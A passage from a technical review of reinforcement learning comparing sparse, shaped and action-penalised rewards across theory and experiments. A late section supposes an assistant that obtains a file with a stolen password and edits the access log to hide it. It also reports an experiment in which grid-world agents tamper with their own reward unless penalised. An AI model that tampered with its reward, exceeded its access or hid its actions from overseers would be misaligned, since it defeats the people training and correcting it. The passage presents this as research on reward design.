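Laidlaw and colleagues tested their explanation on 155 deterministic environments: 67 based on Atari games, 55 levels from the Procgen collection of games, and 33 small grid worlds. They shortened some tasks and listed every state and transition, up to tens of millions of states per environment, so they could calculate the random policy's Q-function exactly and check whether always choosing the action with the highest Q-value would be optimal. The table compares the result of this check with whether PPO found an optimal policy within five million steps.

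| Is it optimal to be greedy on the random policy's values? | PPO succeeded | PPO failed |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | 80 | 24 |
| No | 15 | 36 |

In about two thirds of the environments, a learner could play optimally by estimating how well random play would go after each action and choosing the action with the highest estimate. PPO solved 77 per cent of these environments and 29 per cent of the others.

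The effective horizon also predicted how long learning took. Among environments that PPO solved, the rank correlation between the predicted and actual number of steps was 0.81, compared with 0.24 for the worst-case bound. The predictions were typically off by a factor of 31, and the worst-case bound by a factor of 72 billion. For DQN, the correlation was 0.74 and the typical error was a factor of 67.

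These results come from existing benchmarks, which researchers may have designed or kept partly because their algorithms could learn from them. The tasks also last at most 200 steps. An effective horizon is hard to calculate without a complete table of the environment, so a designer usually can't use it to decide in advance whether a sparse reward will work.

Adding random transitions changed the results little. In *The Effective Horizon Explains Deep RL Performance in Stochastic Environments*, Laidlaw, Zhu and colleagues (2023) gave each action in the 155 environments a 25 per cent chance of being replaced by the previous one. In more than half of the environments, acting greedily on the random policy's values still achieved at least 95 per cent of the best possible return. They also built a version of GORP that uses neural networks, which solved 85 per cent of the environments that both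 PPO and DQN solved, and none of those where both failed.

### Predicting the effect of shaping and pre-training

A theory of sparse rewards should also predict how much a learner gains from a denser reward. Laidlaw and colleagues used potential-based shaping to make 77 versions of the 33 grid worlds and measured the change in the number of steps. The correlation between the predicted and actual change was 0.48 for PPO and 0.35 for DQN. The typical prediction was wrong by a factor of 2.4 for PPO and 12 for DQN.

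Their own comparison suggests that these predictions are less accurate than they say. Several older bounds ignore the reward and so predict no change, yet their typical errors were only 1.3 for PPO and 1.9 for DQN. In half of the cases, then, shaping changed the number of steps PPO needed by a factor of 1.3 or less in either direction. The effective horizon was useful for ranking the cases by how much shaping helped, but it predicted the size of the effect less accurately than a guess of "no change". For DQN, an older bound based on looking only a fixed number of steps ahead ranked the cases better, with a correlation of 0.70.

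Shaping could still be useful despite its small typical effect. A ratio of learning times can be computed only if the learner succeeds both with and without shaping, so these figures presumably leave out any tasks that became learnable only with shaping. A badly chosen potential can also slow learning, so a mixture of good and bad potentials would have a small typical effect.

A better starting policy can replace random exploration. Laidlaw and colleagues started PPO in 82 environments from policies trained on human play or on similar tasks. They then recalculated the effective horizon, using these policies instead of random play to finish each attempt. The predicted and actual changes had a correlation of 0.57, and the predictions were typically off by a factor of 2.7. Again, predicting no change gave a smaller typical error, a factor of 2.2.

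How sparse a reward is therefore depends partly on the learner. A learner that already gets most cells right earns the corridor's reward much more often than one that presses at random. This matters especially for language models, which begin reinforcement learning after extensive training on text.

### One total or a reward for every step

Theorists have also studied credit assignment by itself. They compare a learner that sees the reward for each step of a task with one that sees only the sum of those rewards. Both learners have the same task and the same total reward, so the difference between them isn't shaping.

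Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025), in *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?*, studied this question for offline data, meaning a fixed collection of recorded attempts. Their method first fits a reward function whose sums match the recorded totals $R$:

$$\hat r = \arg\min_r \sum_{(\tau, R)} \Big( \sum_{t=1}^{T} r(s_t, a_t) - R \Big)^2.$$

Here $\tau$ is an attempt, with states $s_t$ and actions $a_t$. The method then uses $\hat r$ to fill in the missing step rewards, so any algorithm designed for step rewards can learn from the completed data.

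The fitted function has to be right about new policies that combine the recorded steps differently, not just match the totals of the old attempts. Jia and colleagues prove that it is enough for the old attempts to cover the individual steps, even if they rarely include a particular sequence of steps. For example, in a task with one state at each of ten steps and two actions to choose from, a policy that acts at random produces any particular sequence of actions about once in 1,024 attempts, but it takes each action at each step in half of them.

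They define a coverage coefficient $C$ as the largest ratio, over all steps, states and actions, between how often the new policy takes an action in a state and how often the recorded policy did. In the ten-step example it is 2. If totals lie between 0 and 1, then with probability at least $1-\delta$ the error in the estimated value of the new policy is at most of order

$$T^{3/2}\sqrt{\frac{C \log(|\mathcal R|/\delta)}{n}},$$

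where $n$ is the number of recorded attempts and $|\mathcal R|$ is the number of candidate reward functions. The number of attempts needed for an error of $\epsilon$ therefore grows with $T^3 C/\epsilon^2$, so seeing only totals costs at most a polynomial factor in the length of the task.

Potential-based shaping helps explain why the fitted function works. Suppose the function matches every recorded total, and the data combine every route into a state with every route out of it. Two routes into the same state must then have the same accumulated error, because both have a correct total when followed by the same route out. If we call this error $g(s)$, the error on a move from $s$ to $s'$ is $g(s') - g(s)$. These errors cancel along any new route, just as undiscounted shaping rewards do. The learner may be wrong about the rewards for individual steps, but only in a way that doesn't affect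 its choice of policy.

Jia and colleagues conclude that any advantage of step rewards in practice probably comes from weaknesses in current algorithms. This conclusion holds only if the coverage coefficient $C$ is small. With data from random ten-press attempts in the corridor, only one attempt in 1,024 includes the correct press in the last cell, so $C$ for the best policy is 1,024. The number of trials needed to find the reward still grows exponentially with the number of presses, but in this bound the growth appears in $C$ instead of in the power of $T$.

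Their paper also considers learners that can run extra attempts from intermediate steps to estimate how good each step was. They prove that the advantage function of any policy, not just the best one, can serve as a step reward without changing which policy is optimal. Using the Q-function as the reward confuses reward with value, as Marklund and colleagues describe, and can lead to a worse policy.

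### When the learner has to explore

A learner that collects its own data has to find good steps as well as assign credit to them. *Outcome-Based Online Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Jia and colleagues, 2025) gives an algorithm that does both using only the total reward from each attempt. Among the combinations of step rewards and value function that fit the data reasonably well, the algorithm favours the one that predicts the highest return. It then follows the resulting policy for part of each attempt and a fixed reference policy for the rest, which helps separate the contributions of different steps.

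When total rewards are between 0 and 1, the algorithm needs about $C_{\text{cov}}\,T^3/\epsilon^2$ attempts, times a term for the complexity of the functions it can choose from. $C_{\text{cov}}$, the coverability, is the coverage coefficient for the best possible dataset. In the ten-cell corridor it is at most 20, because a dataset could be spread evenly over the 20 combinations of cell and button. The bound for an algorithm that receives the reward for every step is smaller by roughly a factor of $T$.

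So a learner that explores well can avoid needing exponentially many trials in the corridor, even with an outcome reward. However, each round of the algorithm requires an optimisation that Chen and colleagues describe as computationally inefficient. A simpler algorithm that first fits the step rewards and then explores as if they were correct can get stuck and never collect the data that would correct its mistakes.

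Chen and colleagues also found a two-step task where seeing only the total reward makes learning take exponentially more attempts. The learner knows all the transition probabilities, and each step's reward is a simple function of a hidden list of $d$ numbers. A learner that sees the reward for each step can get within $\epsilon$ of the best policy after about $d^2/\epsilon^2$ attempts. Any learner that sees only the total needs a number of attempts exponential in $d$ even to get within 0.1 of the best policy with probability at least three quarters.

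The proof shows that the task is as hard as one where the reward is zero unless the learner's choice points close to a hidden direction. When there are many dimensions, almost every direction is far from the hidden one, so most attempts give no useful information. The task has only two steps, so its length can't be the problem. Adding the two rewards hides a pattern that is easy to learn when they are separate. The positive result doesn't help here because it depends on coverability. A learner with step rewards can instead exploit the simple form of the rewards.

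### When every step has to succeed

Ren and Xie (2026), in *When Does Trajectory-Level Supervision Permit Efficient Offline Reinforcement Learning?*, worked out more exactly how many extra attempts a learner needs when its offline data records only total rewards. Each step in their setting has a reward between 0 and 1, so a total can be as high as $T$. They prove that a learner may need on the order of $T^4/\epsilon^2$ attempts, and that their algorithm needs no more than this, apart from the coverage coefficient and logarithmic factors. The known lower bound when the data records the reward at each step is $T^3/\epsilon^2$.

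The difference is one factor of $T$, so a task of 100 steps needs 100 times as many attempts. The hard example has deterministic transitions, one state per step, two actions and a coverage coefficient of at most 2. The extra attempts are therefore needed entirely because the rewards are added together, not because of exploration or unknown transitions. Ren and Xie obtain a similar bound when people only say which of two attempts they prefer, with extra constants that depend on how those preferences relate to the total rewards.

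The cost is much higher when an attempt counts only if every step succeeds. The outcome is then the product of the step results, each 0 or 1, instead of their sum. Ren and Xie prove that for some tasks of this kind, the expected shortfall from the best policy is at least

$$\tfrac14\big(1 - n\,2^{1-T}\big)$$

after $n$ recorded attempts. To bring it below 1/8, a learner needs more than $2^{T-2}$ attempts, which is 256 for ten steps and about 262,000 for twenty. Transitions are again deterministic and the coverage coefficient is at most 2.

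A lock with ten two-way switches shows why good coverage doesn't help. If the switches are set at random, each is correct in half of the attempts, but all ten are correct in only one attempt in 1,024. Nearly every record is therefore the same if the data include only whether the lock opened. Also recording whether each switch was correct would reveal the whole combination in a single attempt.

If the state records all the earlier switch positions, the lock's reward can also be written as a sum of step rewards, with 1 for the step that opens the lock and 0 for every other step. Jia and colleagues' theorem then applies, but the state just before the lock opens is so rare that the coverage coefficient is 1,024. Both calculations give the same exponential increase in trials.

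In theory, if the final score adds up partial successes, a learner with suitable data may need only polynomially more trials than one that sees each partial success separately. A pass-or-fail reward for a long chain of necessary steps can require exponentially more trials, unless the learner already performs most of the steps correctly.

### Bits per attempt

Language models usually receive rewards of the pass-or-fail kind for mathematics and programming, where a program can check the final answer. Information theory puts a limit on what such a reward can tell the learner. If a fraction $p$ of attempts succeed, each result carries on average

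$$h(p) = -p\log_2 p - (1-p)\log_2(1-p)$$

bits of information. The maximum is 1 bit, at a success rate of 50 per cent. If 1 per cent of attempts succeed, the learner can nearly always predict the result, and it carries only 0.08 bits.

Common training methods sample a group of attempts at each problem and compare each attempt's reward with the group's average. If all the attempts fail, every difference is zero and the group has no effect on the model. The table gives the chance that a group of eight independent attempts includes at least one success.

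| Success rate | Bits per attempt | Groups of 8 with at least one success |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.00 | 99.6% |
| 10% | 0.47 | 57% |
| 1% | 0.08 | 7.7% |
| 0.1% | 0.01 | 0.8% |

In Thinking Machines' *LoRA Without Regret* (2025), John Schulman uses this argument to explain why reinforcement learning changes so little in a language model. A policy gradient update multiplies a direction by a number. The direction that makes an attempt more or less likely depends only on the model and the attempt. The number measures how much better or worse than expected the attempt did, and it is the only part that depends on the reward. An update therefore can't contain more information about the reward than that number does, however large the model or long the attempt.

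Schulman compares this limit with an experiment on about 10,000 mathematics problems, with 32 attempts at each. At 1 bit per attempt, the run could supply at most about 320,000 bits. The experiment used LoRA, which keeps the original model fixed and trains a small set of added parameters. Even the smallest version, with about 3 million added parameters, learned as well as a fully trained model. This fits the argument, but it shows only that the necessary change fit in the added parameters, not how many bits the model learned.

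In *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, 2025), Toby Ord weighs the same limit against the amount of text a model must generate for each reward. He estimates that pre-training, in which a model learns to predict the next token (a word or part of a word), supplies about 3 bits per token for most of the process. In reinforcement learning, a model may generate 10,000 tokens or more before it receives a single bit, and on the longest tasks perhaps a million. He estimates that reinforcement learning provides between 1,000 and 1,000,000 times less information per hour of training than pre-training.

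These figures are upper limits, and Ord warns that a lower limit doesn't necessarily mean less learning. A designer can raise the limit by scoring partial success. Information also varies in value. Whether an attempt succeeded is nearly always relevant to the task, but the exact wording of a hasty website comment seldom is.

The limit also applies only to the reward. In the corridor, a learner sees after every press whether it has moved forward or returned to the start, so the observations alone provide 1 bit per press. A learner that builds a map uses this information, while a basic policy gradient method ignores it until a reward arrives. Thinking Machines accordingly notes that the limit may hold only for policy gradient methods. Stanford AI Lab's *RL Throws Away Almost Everything Evaluators Have to Say* extends the point to research agents. Their runs last 5 to 30 minutes and produce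 error messages and records of every tool they used, but standard training reduces all of this to a single number.

### Why a few bits can be enough

*How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* (2026) makes the main objection to the argument from bits, which is that reinforcement learning works quickly in practice. It can take a language model from barely managing a task to near-perfect performance in hundreds or a few thousand updates, and sometimes produces strong gains in ten. The essay's explanation is that a pass-or-fail reward supplies very few bits but all of them concern success, while pre-training supplies many bits about everything in a text, few of which bear on any given task. The essay adds that training a model to imitate its own successful attempts works less well than policy gradients, even though imitation gives feedback on every token.

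The author calls this account speculative and reports no measurements, but the arithmetic is compatible with it. DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a reasoning model, trained on 512 attempts per update. Ten updates of that size would supply at most 5,120 bits, one per attempt, which may be plenty for a model that needs only a small correction.

The arrangement of the ten-cell corridor contains 10 bits of information, one for each cell. A learner that knows none of them gets out in about one of every 1,024 ten-press attempts, and the result of its first attempt provides about 0.01 bits. A learner that knows nine of them succeeds half the time by guessing the last one, so a single attempt provides the missing bit.

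The objection therefore does not solve the problem of finding the first success. The essay accepts that a model needs a reasonable success rate before reinforcement learning can work, and that developers increasingly prepare models for this with extra training on examples that resemble the task. It also accepts that the scarcity of bits explains why programs learning Atari games from scratch needed so much more practice than people do. If the starting policy never succeeds, every attempt gets the same reward, and a policy gradient learner learns nothing, however many attempts it makes.

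## What leaving out action terms does to learning

Penalizing each action gives a learner something to learn from before its first success. This can speed up the search for the goal or stop it altogether, depending on which actions receive the largest penalties.

### A flat cost per step

*Complexity Analysis of Real-Time Reinforcement Learning* (Koenig and Simmons, 1993) studies a Q-learner exploring a deterministic world of $n$ states. Its Q-values start at zero, it always takes the action with the highest value, and each update replaces the old value completely. If the only reward is 1 at the goal, the learner wanders at random until it gets there, which can take a number of steps exponential in $n$ on average. If every action instead gives a reward of $-1$, the same learner reaches the goal within $O(n^3)$ steps.

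The penalty marks the actions the learner has already tried, though it contains no information about where the goal is. In the corridor, a wrong press at the start lowers that button's entry from 0 to −1, so the learner presses the other button next.

A counting argument explains the cube. Write $U(s)$ for the highest entry in state $s$. A move from $s$ to $s'$ replaces an entry equal to $U(s)$ with $-1 + U(s')$, so the sum of the whole table changes by

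$$-1 + U(s') - U(s).$$

The $U$ terms cancel along a path, as the potentials do in potential-based shaping, and the sum falls by about 1 per move, with a small correction for moves that leave the learner where it was. No entry can fall below the true value of its action, which is at worst about $-n$. With $n$ states and up to $n$ different actions in each, the sum can't fall below about $-n^3$, so the learner must reach the goal before the sum gets that low. For the ten-cell corridor, the same calculation gives a maximum of 175 presses, compared with an average of 2,046 for random pressing.

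High starting values have the same effect without any action term. Koenig (1997), in *Goal-Directed Acting with Incomplete Information*, kept the reward of 1 at the goal, discounted it, and started every entry at 1. With $\gamma = 0.9$, a wrong press at the start of the corridor now lowers its entry to 0.9 while the untried button stays at 1. Koenig proved that the order $n^3$ bound still holds, by converting each entry $Q_1$ of this table into an entry of the penalised learner's table:

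$$Q_2 = -1 - \log_\gamma Q_1.$$

The conversion preserves the order of the entries, so both learners choose the same actions until they reach the goal. The speed therefore comes from optimism about untried actions. A designer can also supply this optimism through the starting values, much as they can move a potential into those values.

The optimism disappears if the starting values are too low, as in Müller and Kudenko's analysis, and the learner then repeats whatever it tried first. Random transitions also weaken the guarantee, because a run of bad luck can push a good action's entry below its true value, and a learner that always takes the action with the highest entry may never try it again. Koenig left the analysis of worlds with random transitions to future work.

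A learner that keeps a map benefits less from an action penalty. Koenig and Simmons's *Exploration with and without a Map* proves that no algorithm without prior knowledge of the world can improve on order $n^3$ steps in the worst case, but it also describes a family of worlds where a map helps a great deal. With 101 states, the penalised Q-learner can need at least 62,475 steps, while a version that uses a map to take the shortest known route to the next untried action needs at most 3,974.

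### What the flat cost changes in the task

With discounting, a flat cost and a goal reward rank all policies identically. An agent that takes $d$ steps to reach the goal pays a discounted total of

$$-\frac{1-\gamma^d}{1-\gamma} = -\frac{1}{1-\gamma} + \frac{1}{1-\gamma}\,\gamma^d,$$

which is a constant plus a goal reward multiplied by $1/(1-\gamma)$. This accounts for a result in *Designing Rewards for Fast Learning*, which recommends penalising steps partly because it widens the action gap, the difference in value between the best action and the second best. In its example, with $\gamma = 0.95$, the gap is about 0.0024 with a goal reward and 0.0485 with a step penalty. The ratio is 20, or $1/(1-0.95)$, so a goal reward of 20 would widen the gap just as much.

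An undiscounted step penalty defines a different task from a discounted goal reward wherever the agent can get stuck. *Representations of Decision-Theoretic Planning Tasks* (Koenig and Liu, 2000) considers robots near staircases and steep slopes. Suppose a five-step route has a 10 per cent chance of trapping the robot permanently, and a ten-step route is safe. With a goal reward of 1 and $\gamma = 0.9$, the short route is worth $0.9 \times 0.9^5$, about 0.53, and the safe one $0.9^{10}$, about 0.35, so the robot takes the short route. With an undiscounted penalty of 1 per step, a trapped robot's penalties add up forever, so the safe route is better.

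### Robots that learn from −1 per step

Vasan, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Sparse Rewards for Goal-Reaching Reinforcement Learning*, tested a constant penalty of −1 per step on robot arms. In simulation, a two-jointed arm had to bring its fingertip to a target. They trained 30 agents on each of three rewards, using the same algorithm and settings. The first reward was minus the distance to the target, with 1 per step inside it. The second was 1 per step inside the target and 0 elsewhere. The third was −1 per step until the fingertip reached the target and almost stopped.

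The arm learned fastest with the distance reward and slowest with the flat cost. But once trained, the flat-cost policies reached the target about three times as fast as the distance-trained ones in the easy version of the task, and about twice as fast in the hard version. In the hard version, they also scored higher on the distance reward itself.

Some of the improvement may come from the rule for ending attempts rather than from the reward. Flat-cost attempts ended when the arm came to rest on the target, whereas the others always ran for 1,000 steps and never required the arm to stop.

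Vasan and colleagues then trained four real robots from camera images, starting from scratch. They first measured how often random behaviour reached the goal, and aimed for at least ten times in 20,000 steps. A Franka arm reached it about 13 times when attempts were limited to 75 or 150 steps, but about 8 times when the limit was 750, because a robot stuck in an unhelpful position stayed there longer. All four robots learned their tasks. A UR5 arm took 100,000 steps, or 1.1 hours of movement, and a small wheeled robot took 160,000 steps, or 4.4 hours. On the two real arms, the flat penalty produced only slightly faster policies than a guiding reward.

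*NFQ2.0* (2025) found a similar delay when an agent had to swing up a pole on a cart and balance it. With a simple time cost, the agent largely wasted many early attempts, but once it found the goal region, its costs fell about as quickly as with a shaped cost. The best policies trained with the time cost swung the pole up much as those trained with the shaped cost did, but balanced it slightly less steadily, so the gain in final quality that Vasan and colleagues found doesn't always appear.

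In both experiments, the flat penalty did little to speed up the search. A likely reason is that neural networks generalise, so when training lowers the value of an action the agent has tried, it also lowers the values of similar untried actions. Those actions then stand out less than they would if the values were stored in a table.

### A cost on the right action

A penalty that is larger for the useful actions has the opposite effect. *Deep Exploration via Randomized Value Functions* (2017) illustrates this with a test problem called Deep Sea. A diver starts in the top left corner of an $N \times N$ grid and sinks one row per step, moving left or right. As in the corridor, the button for "right" varies from cell to cell. Each move right along the diagonal carries a penalty of $0.01/N$, and moves left carry none. A chest in the bottom right corner holds either treasure, with a reward of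 1, or a bomb, with a reward of −1, with equal probability. Only a diver who goes right at every step can open it.

If the chest holds treasure, the best return is 0.99, so the cost hardly affects what is worth doing. Its effect on learning is much larger:

- A learner that always follows its best current estimate expects nothing from the chest on average, and going right costs something. It goes left and never finds out.
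- A learner that adds random moves to those estimates needs on the order of $2^N$ attempts. For $N = 50$ that is more than a quadrillion.
- A learner that assumes the best about anything it hasn't seen expects treasure, goes right wherever it knows how, and learns the best policy within $N$ attempts.

Without the cost, the first learner would still be impractically slow. It would have no preference between left and right, so it would move at random and reach the chest once in $2^N$ attempts. With the cost, it never reaches the chest. The optimistic learner is equally fast in both cases.

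Osband, Doron and colleagues (2019) made Deep Sea a standard benchmark in *Behaviour Suite for Reinforcement Learning*, with the treasure always present. They ran ordinary DQN, a policy gradient method and Bootstrapped DQN, which was designed for exploration, for 10,000 attempts on grids of up to 50 rows. Only Bootstrapped DQN worked on the larger grids.

### When standing still is the best thing yet found

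Energy and torque penalties put robots in the diver's position. Suppose an attempt that involves moving costs $c$ in effort and succeeds with probability $p$, and success earns $M$. Moving is better than standing still only if

$$pM > c.$$

At the start of training, $p$ is close to zero, so the learner correctly finds that moving loses reward. It then moves less, which makes $p$ even smaller.

In *Is Bang-Bang Control All You Need?*, Seyde, Gilitschenski and colleagues (2021) trained the same simulated bodies with a dense reward, a sparse reward, and a sparse reward with an action cost. The usual kind of policy draws its forces from a bell curve whose centre and width it learns. On the cart-pole and the two-legged walker, this policy solved the sparse task without the action cost. With the cost, its return converged to zero because it reduced its effort instead of searching for the reward.

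A "bang-bang" policy, which can only push with full force in one direction or the other, solved the tasks despite the effort penalty. All its actions incur the same penalty, so the penalty is constant across steps and no longer favours staying still.

The same failure appears with other algorithms. *Model-Free Active Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (2024) uses a cart-pole task that gives a reward of 1 for each step the pole is nearly upright and the cart nearly central, and subtracts 0.1 for each step the cart is moved. An attempt with 100 moving steps must therefore earn the reward on more than ten steps to end with a positive total, and algorithms like DQN remain still. In *SOMBRL* (2025), Dreamer, an algorithm that learns a model of its environment, explored too little once actions were penalized. A version that also sought out situations where the model's predictions were uncertain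 performed much better.

A dense task reward doesn't always prevent this. *Controlling the Solo12 Quadruped Robot with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2023) rewarded a four-legged robot for following a commanded speed, but the robot could still learn to ignore the command and stand still, because that reduced several penalties at once. In *Advanced Skills by Learning Locomotion and Local Navigation End-to-End* (2022), a legged robot received its main reward at the end of each attempt and larger penalties while it walked, so it learned to wait until the last moment and then sprint to the target. To correct this, the designers added a penalty for waiting far from the target.

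*Reinforcement Learning Control of a Forestry Crane Manipulator* (2021) gives figures for training a crane to grasp a log, with and without an energy incentive. The incentive scaled down the reward for success as energy use rose.

| | No energy term | Energy term |
|---|---|---|
| Successful grasps | 97% | 81% |
| Time per grasp | 3.6 s | 4.6 s |
| Energy (relative) | 1 | 0.39 |
| Training steps | 35 million | 80 million |

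The crane earns nothing under this reward for standing still, so the reward never encouraged it to do so. Even so, training took more than twice as long, and the crane missed more logs. Whether the slower training and missed logs amount to an overall loss depends on the price of fuel.

### Why engineers keep the penalties

Without an action cost, the best controller often uses full force all the time. Seyde and colleagues derive this from optimal control theory. Suppose forces $a$ run from −1 to 1 and affect the motion linearly. Let $w$ be the benefit of one more unit of force at a given moment, and $c(a)$ its cost. The best force maximises

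$$w\,a - c(a).$$

With no cost, the best action is 1 when $w$ is positive and −1 when it is negative. With a cost of $|a|$, the controller does nothing while $w$ is between −1 and 1 and otherwise uses full force. A cost of $a^2$ makes the action proportional to $w$, with $a = w/2$ up to the limits.

On most of the standard simulated tasks, learned policies restricted to full force scored about as well as unrestricted ones, which tended to choose extreme forces anyway. This does no damage in a simulator, but it wears out real motors and gears. *Learning Robust Autonomous Navigation and Locomotion for Wheeled-Legged Robots* (2024) therefore penalises torque to protect the actuators and save energy, and joint speeds and accelerations to avoid vibration. Such penalties slow learning and also reduce performance. In Seyde and colleagues' tests, they made movements smoother, but the gaits became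 only slightly more robust to disturbances, and the four-legged robot scored lower on the original task.

A common compromise is to introduce the penalties late. The Solo12 designers used the reward

$$r = r_{\text{speed}} - k\, r_{\text{penalties}}$$

and raised $k$ slowly from 0 to 1, so that the robot first learned to follow commands in any manner it could. *Towards Embodiment Scaling Laws in Robot Locomotion* (2025) does the same across about a thousand robot bodies, and reports that training becomes less sensitive to the exact size of each penalty. *Energy-Aware Path Following* (2026) trains an electric vehicle in five phases and gives energy a weight of zero in the first four.

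*Curriculum Reinforcement Learning for Complex Reward Functions* (2024) compared this approach with training on the full reward throughout. Where the penalties interfered with the task, agents trained on the full reward got stuck only avoiding penalties, while agents that learned the task first could then learn to avoid the penalties as well. Most of the benefit came from the network weights learned in the first phase. *Decoupling Task and Behavior* (2026) extends the method to more robot tasks and stores both rewards for every recorded move, so the agent can reuse its early experience after the switch. The method helps most when the task is learnable but the penalties discourage the exploration needed to learn it.

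Introducing a penalty late in training is not always better. In *Reward Function Design for Crowd Simulation via Reinforcement Learning* (2023), simulated pedestrians who had to cross a crowded centre took much longer to learn to navigate when their energy use was penalised from the start. But in a scenario with a moving car, penalising energy use from the start gave the best results, because the pedestrians learned to wait for the car to pass.

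### Any action can become part of the state

A designer can turn every action term into a state-only reward by making the state larger. If each new state also records the previous state and the action just taken,

$$\tilde s_{t+1} = (s_{t+1},\, s_t,\, a_t),$$

then $R(s_t, a_t)$ is a function of $\tilde s_{t+1}$ alone. Engineers already do something similar. To penalise jerky control, Seyde and colleagues added the previous action to the state. The penalty then compares an entry in the state before the move with the same entry after it, which makes it formally state-only.

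Rewriting an action penalty as a function of the state doesn't help a robot that has learned to stand still. A penalty for the fall in battery charge is state-only, but it discourages movement just as a torque penalty does. A fixed penalty per step also works equally well in either form. Learning speed therefore depends on which behaviour the reward penalises before the learner has found the goal, not on whether the penalty is written in terms of actions or states.

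A ban on action terms restricts the reward only if the designer also limits the state to things that matter in themselves. Most robot owners would include the battery charge and the condition of the gears, but not a log of motor commands, which would let the reward penalize actions indirectly. By this standard, a torque penalty is a proxy for wear and electricity use. Engineers use it because it can be computed at every step, while gear wear may take months to show.

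The restriction also limits what the designer can ask for. If two policies produce the same sequence of states, every state-only reward gives them the same return. Suppose one assistant obtains a file by asking for access and another by using a stolen password. If the state records only the files on the disk, no state-only reward can give the first a higher return. The designer could add the access log to the state, but an assistant that can steal a password may also be able to edit the log. The training program, by contrast, receives the action directly from the policy, before the action affects the world.

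*Satisfied, Not Solving* (2026) tested a term of this kind. An agent in a grid world had to fetch a key and open a door, but it could also take an action that tampered with its own reward. The experimenters penalized that action by different amounts and trained 20 agents at each penalty.

| Price of tampering | Agents that solved the task | Tampering per step (median) | Length of late attempts (median steps) |
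|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 of 20 | 0.061 | 635 |
| 0.01 | 3 of 20 | 0.043 | 627 |
| 0.1 | 20 of 20 | 0.010 | 35 |
| 1 | 20 of 20 | 0.000 | 22 |

With a tampering penalty of 0.01, the best policy still tampered once at the start of each attempt. At 0.1, tampering was no longer worthwhile, and every agent solved the task, though more slowly than agents that could not tamper. On a measure of success over all of training, agents scored 0.601 with a penalty of 0.1 and 0.816 with a penalty of 1, compared with 0.901 when tampering was impossible.

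The experimenters knew which action was tampering, so they could penalize it. A designer who can't list the forbidden actions in advance needs someone to judge actions as they occur, as the overseer does in MONA.

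## Shaped and unshaped training compared in experiments

In theory, a sparse reward can have no effect on learning speed or make learning exponentially slower. In experiments that train the same learner on both sparse and shaped rewards, the results range from a tenfold slowdown with the sparse reward to cases where the sparse reward works better.

### Dota 2

The best-known comparison comes from Dota 2, a video game in which two teams fight to destroy each other's base. OpenAI first built a program for a simplified, one-on-one version. The program learned by playing against itself, with extra rewards for kills, "last hits" (the final blow on an enemy soldier, which earns gold) and similar signs of progress.

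OpenAI (2018) then trained a version whose reward depended only on whether it won or lost. It learned about ten times more slowly, and its progress partly stalled midway through training. It reached a rating of 70 on TrueSkill, which is calculated from match results. OpenAI describes this as semi-professional level. The best program with the shaped reward reached 90. Some of that gap may come from longer or larger training, because OpenAI reported that the win-only run used 4,500 processor cores and 16 graphics processors but gave no matching figures for its best program.

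The slowdown comes from credit assignment, because the learner has to judge every action in a game from a single win or loss. A shortage of wins can't explain it. A program that plays against itself wins about half its games however badly it plays, so each result carries close to the maximum of 1 bit.

Longer training can sometimes replace a shaping reward. OpenAI used a special reward to teach its one-on-one program "creep blocking", standing in the way of one's own soldiers to slow them down. Later, a team member left a two-on-two program training over a holiday, and it learned creep blocking without that reward.

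*Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Berner, Brockman and colleagues, 2019) describes the program that beat the world champions at the full game of Dota 2, which has five players on each side and lasts about 45 minutes, or 20,000 actions per player. The program's shaped reward gave each player 5 for a win and 0.006 for each unit of gold, so before other adjustments 834 gold was worth more than winning. Berner and colleagues modelled the reward loosely on potential-based shaping, but note that the guarantees don't apply. For example, a player who loses gold keeps the reward for earning it.

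A small-scale experiment removed every reward except the one for the final result. The program still reached a TrueSkill of 155, well above a hand-written program's 100, though with "a large penalty to sample efficiency". It played the opening worse than the shaped version but learned to coordinate fights near the end of the game. This fits the credit-assignment explanation, since late actions are closest to the reward. These ratings come from a different version of the game, so they aren't comparable with the earlier ratings of 70 and 90.

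The 2019 experiment also changed the discount. The shaped run used a horizon of about 180 seconds, at which a win half an hour away counts for about 1/22,000 of its full value. A learner with no other reward would then have almost no reason to play the opening well, so Berner and colleagues extended the horizon to an hour for the sparse run, which raises the fraction to about 0.6. A designer who removes the shaping without changing the discount may blame the sparse reward for a problem that the discount caused.

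### Aligning crystals

Physicists often have to rotate a crystal until one of its symmetry axes points along an X-ray beam. In *Autonomous Diffractometry Enabled by Visual Reinforcement Learning*, Oppliger, Stifter and colleagues (2026) trained an agent to do this from diffraction images. At each step, the agent turns the crystal by up to 10 degrees around each of two axes. It succeeds if it gets within five degrees of the target in 50 steps.

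Their dense reward pays for progress. If $d_t$ is the angle to the nearest target after step $t$, the reward is

$$R_t = \frac{100\,(d_{t-1}-d_t)}{d_0\sqrt{t}},$$

with another 100 for reaching the target. The sparse reward is −1 per step and 100 at the target. On cubic crystals, for which training normally lasts 200,000 steps, the agent learned more slowly with the sparse reward but performed equally well by the end. Oppliger and colleagues show the difference in speed only as learning curves, averaged over five runs.

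An untrained agent should come across a target fairly often in its 50 moves per attempt, so the task is easier than it sounds. A cubic crystal has six equivalent target directions, and the zones within five degrees of them cover about 1.1 per cent of all orientations. No orientation is more than about 55 degrees from the nearest target, so a few good moves are always enough to reach one.

The dense reward isn't potential-based, because the factor $\sqrt t$ makes early progress worth more than later progress. An agent that moves towards the target on the first step and back on the second keeps about 29 per cent of what it earned on the first. This does no harm in this task, because rocking back and forth always earns less than 100 and going straight to the target earns more.

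### Putting paragraphs back in order

Xiao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Document Reconstruction Unlocks Scalable Long-Context RLVR*, removed two to eight paragraphs from long documents and trained language models to put them back in order. The training set had 14,000 documents averaging 49,000 tokens, and the models made eight attempts at each. The sparse reward was 1 for a perfect order and 0 otherwise. The reward they call dense gave partial credit for the fraction of paragraphs in the right place, if the answer used each removed paragraph once.

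Both are outcome rewards, since each gives one score for a finished answer, but they differ in how often a model early in training gets any reward. With eight paragraphs, a random order is fully correct once in 40,320 attempts, but it has at least one paragraph in the right place about 63 per cent of the time. With two paragraphs, the rewards are identical, because the order is either completely right or completely wrong.

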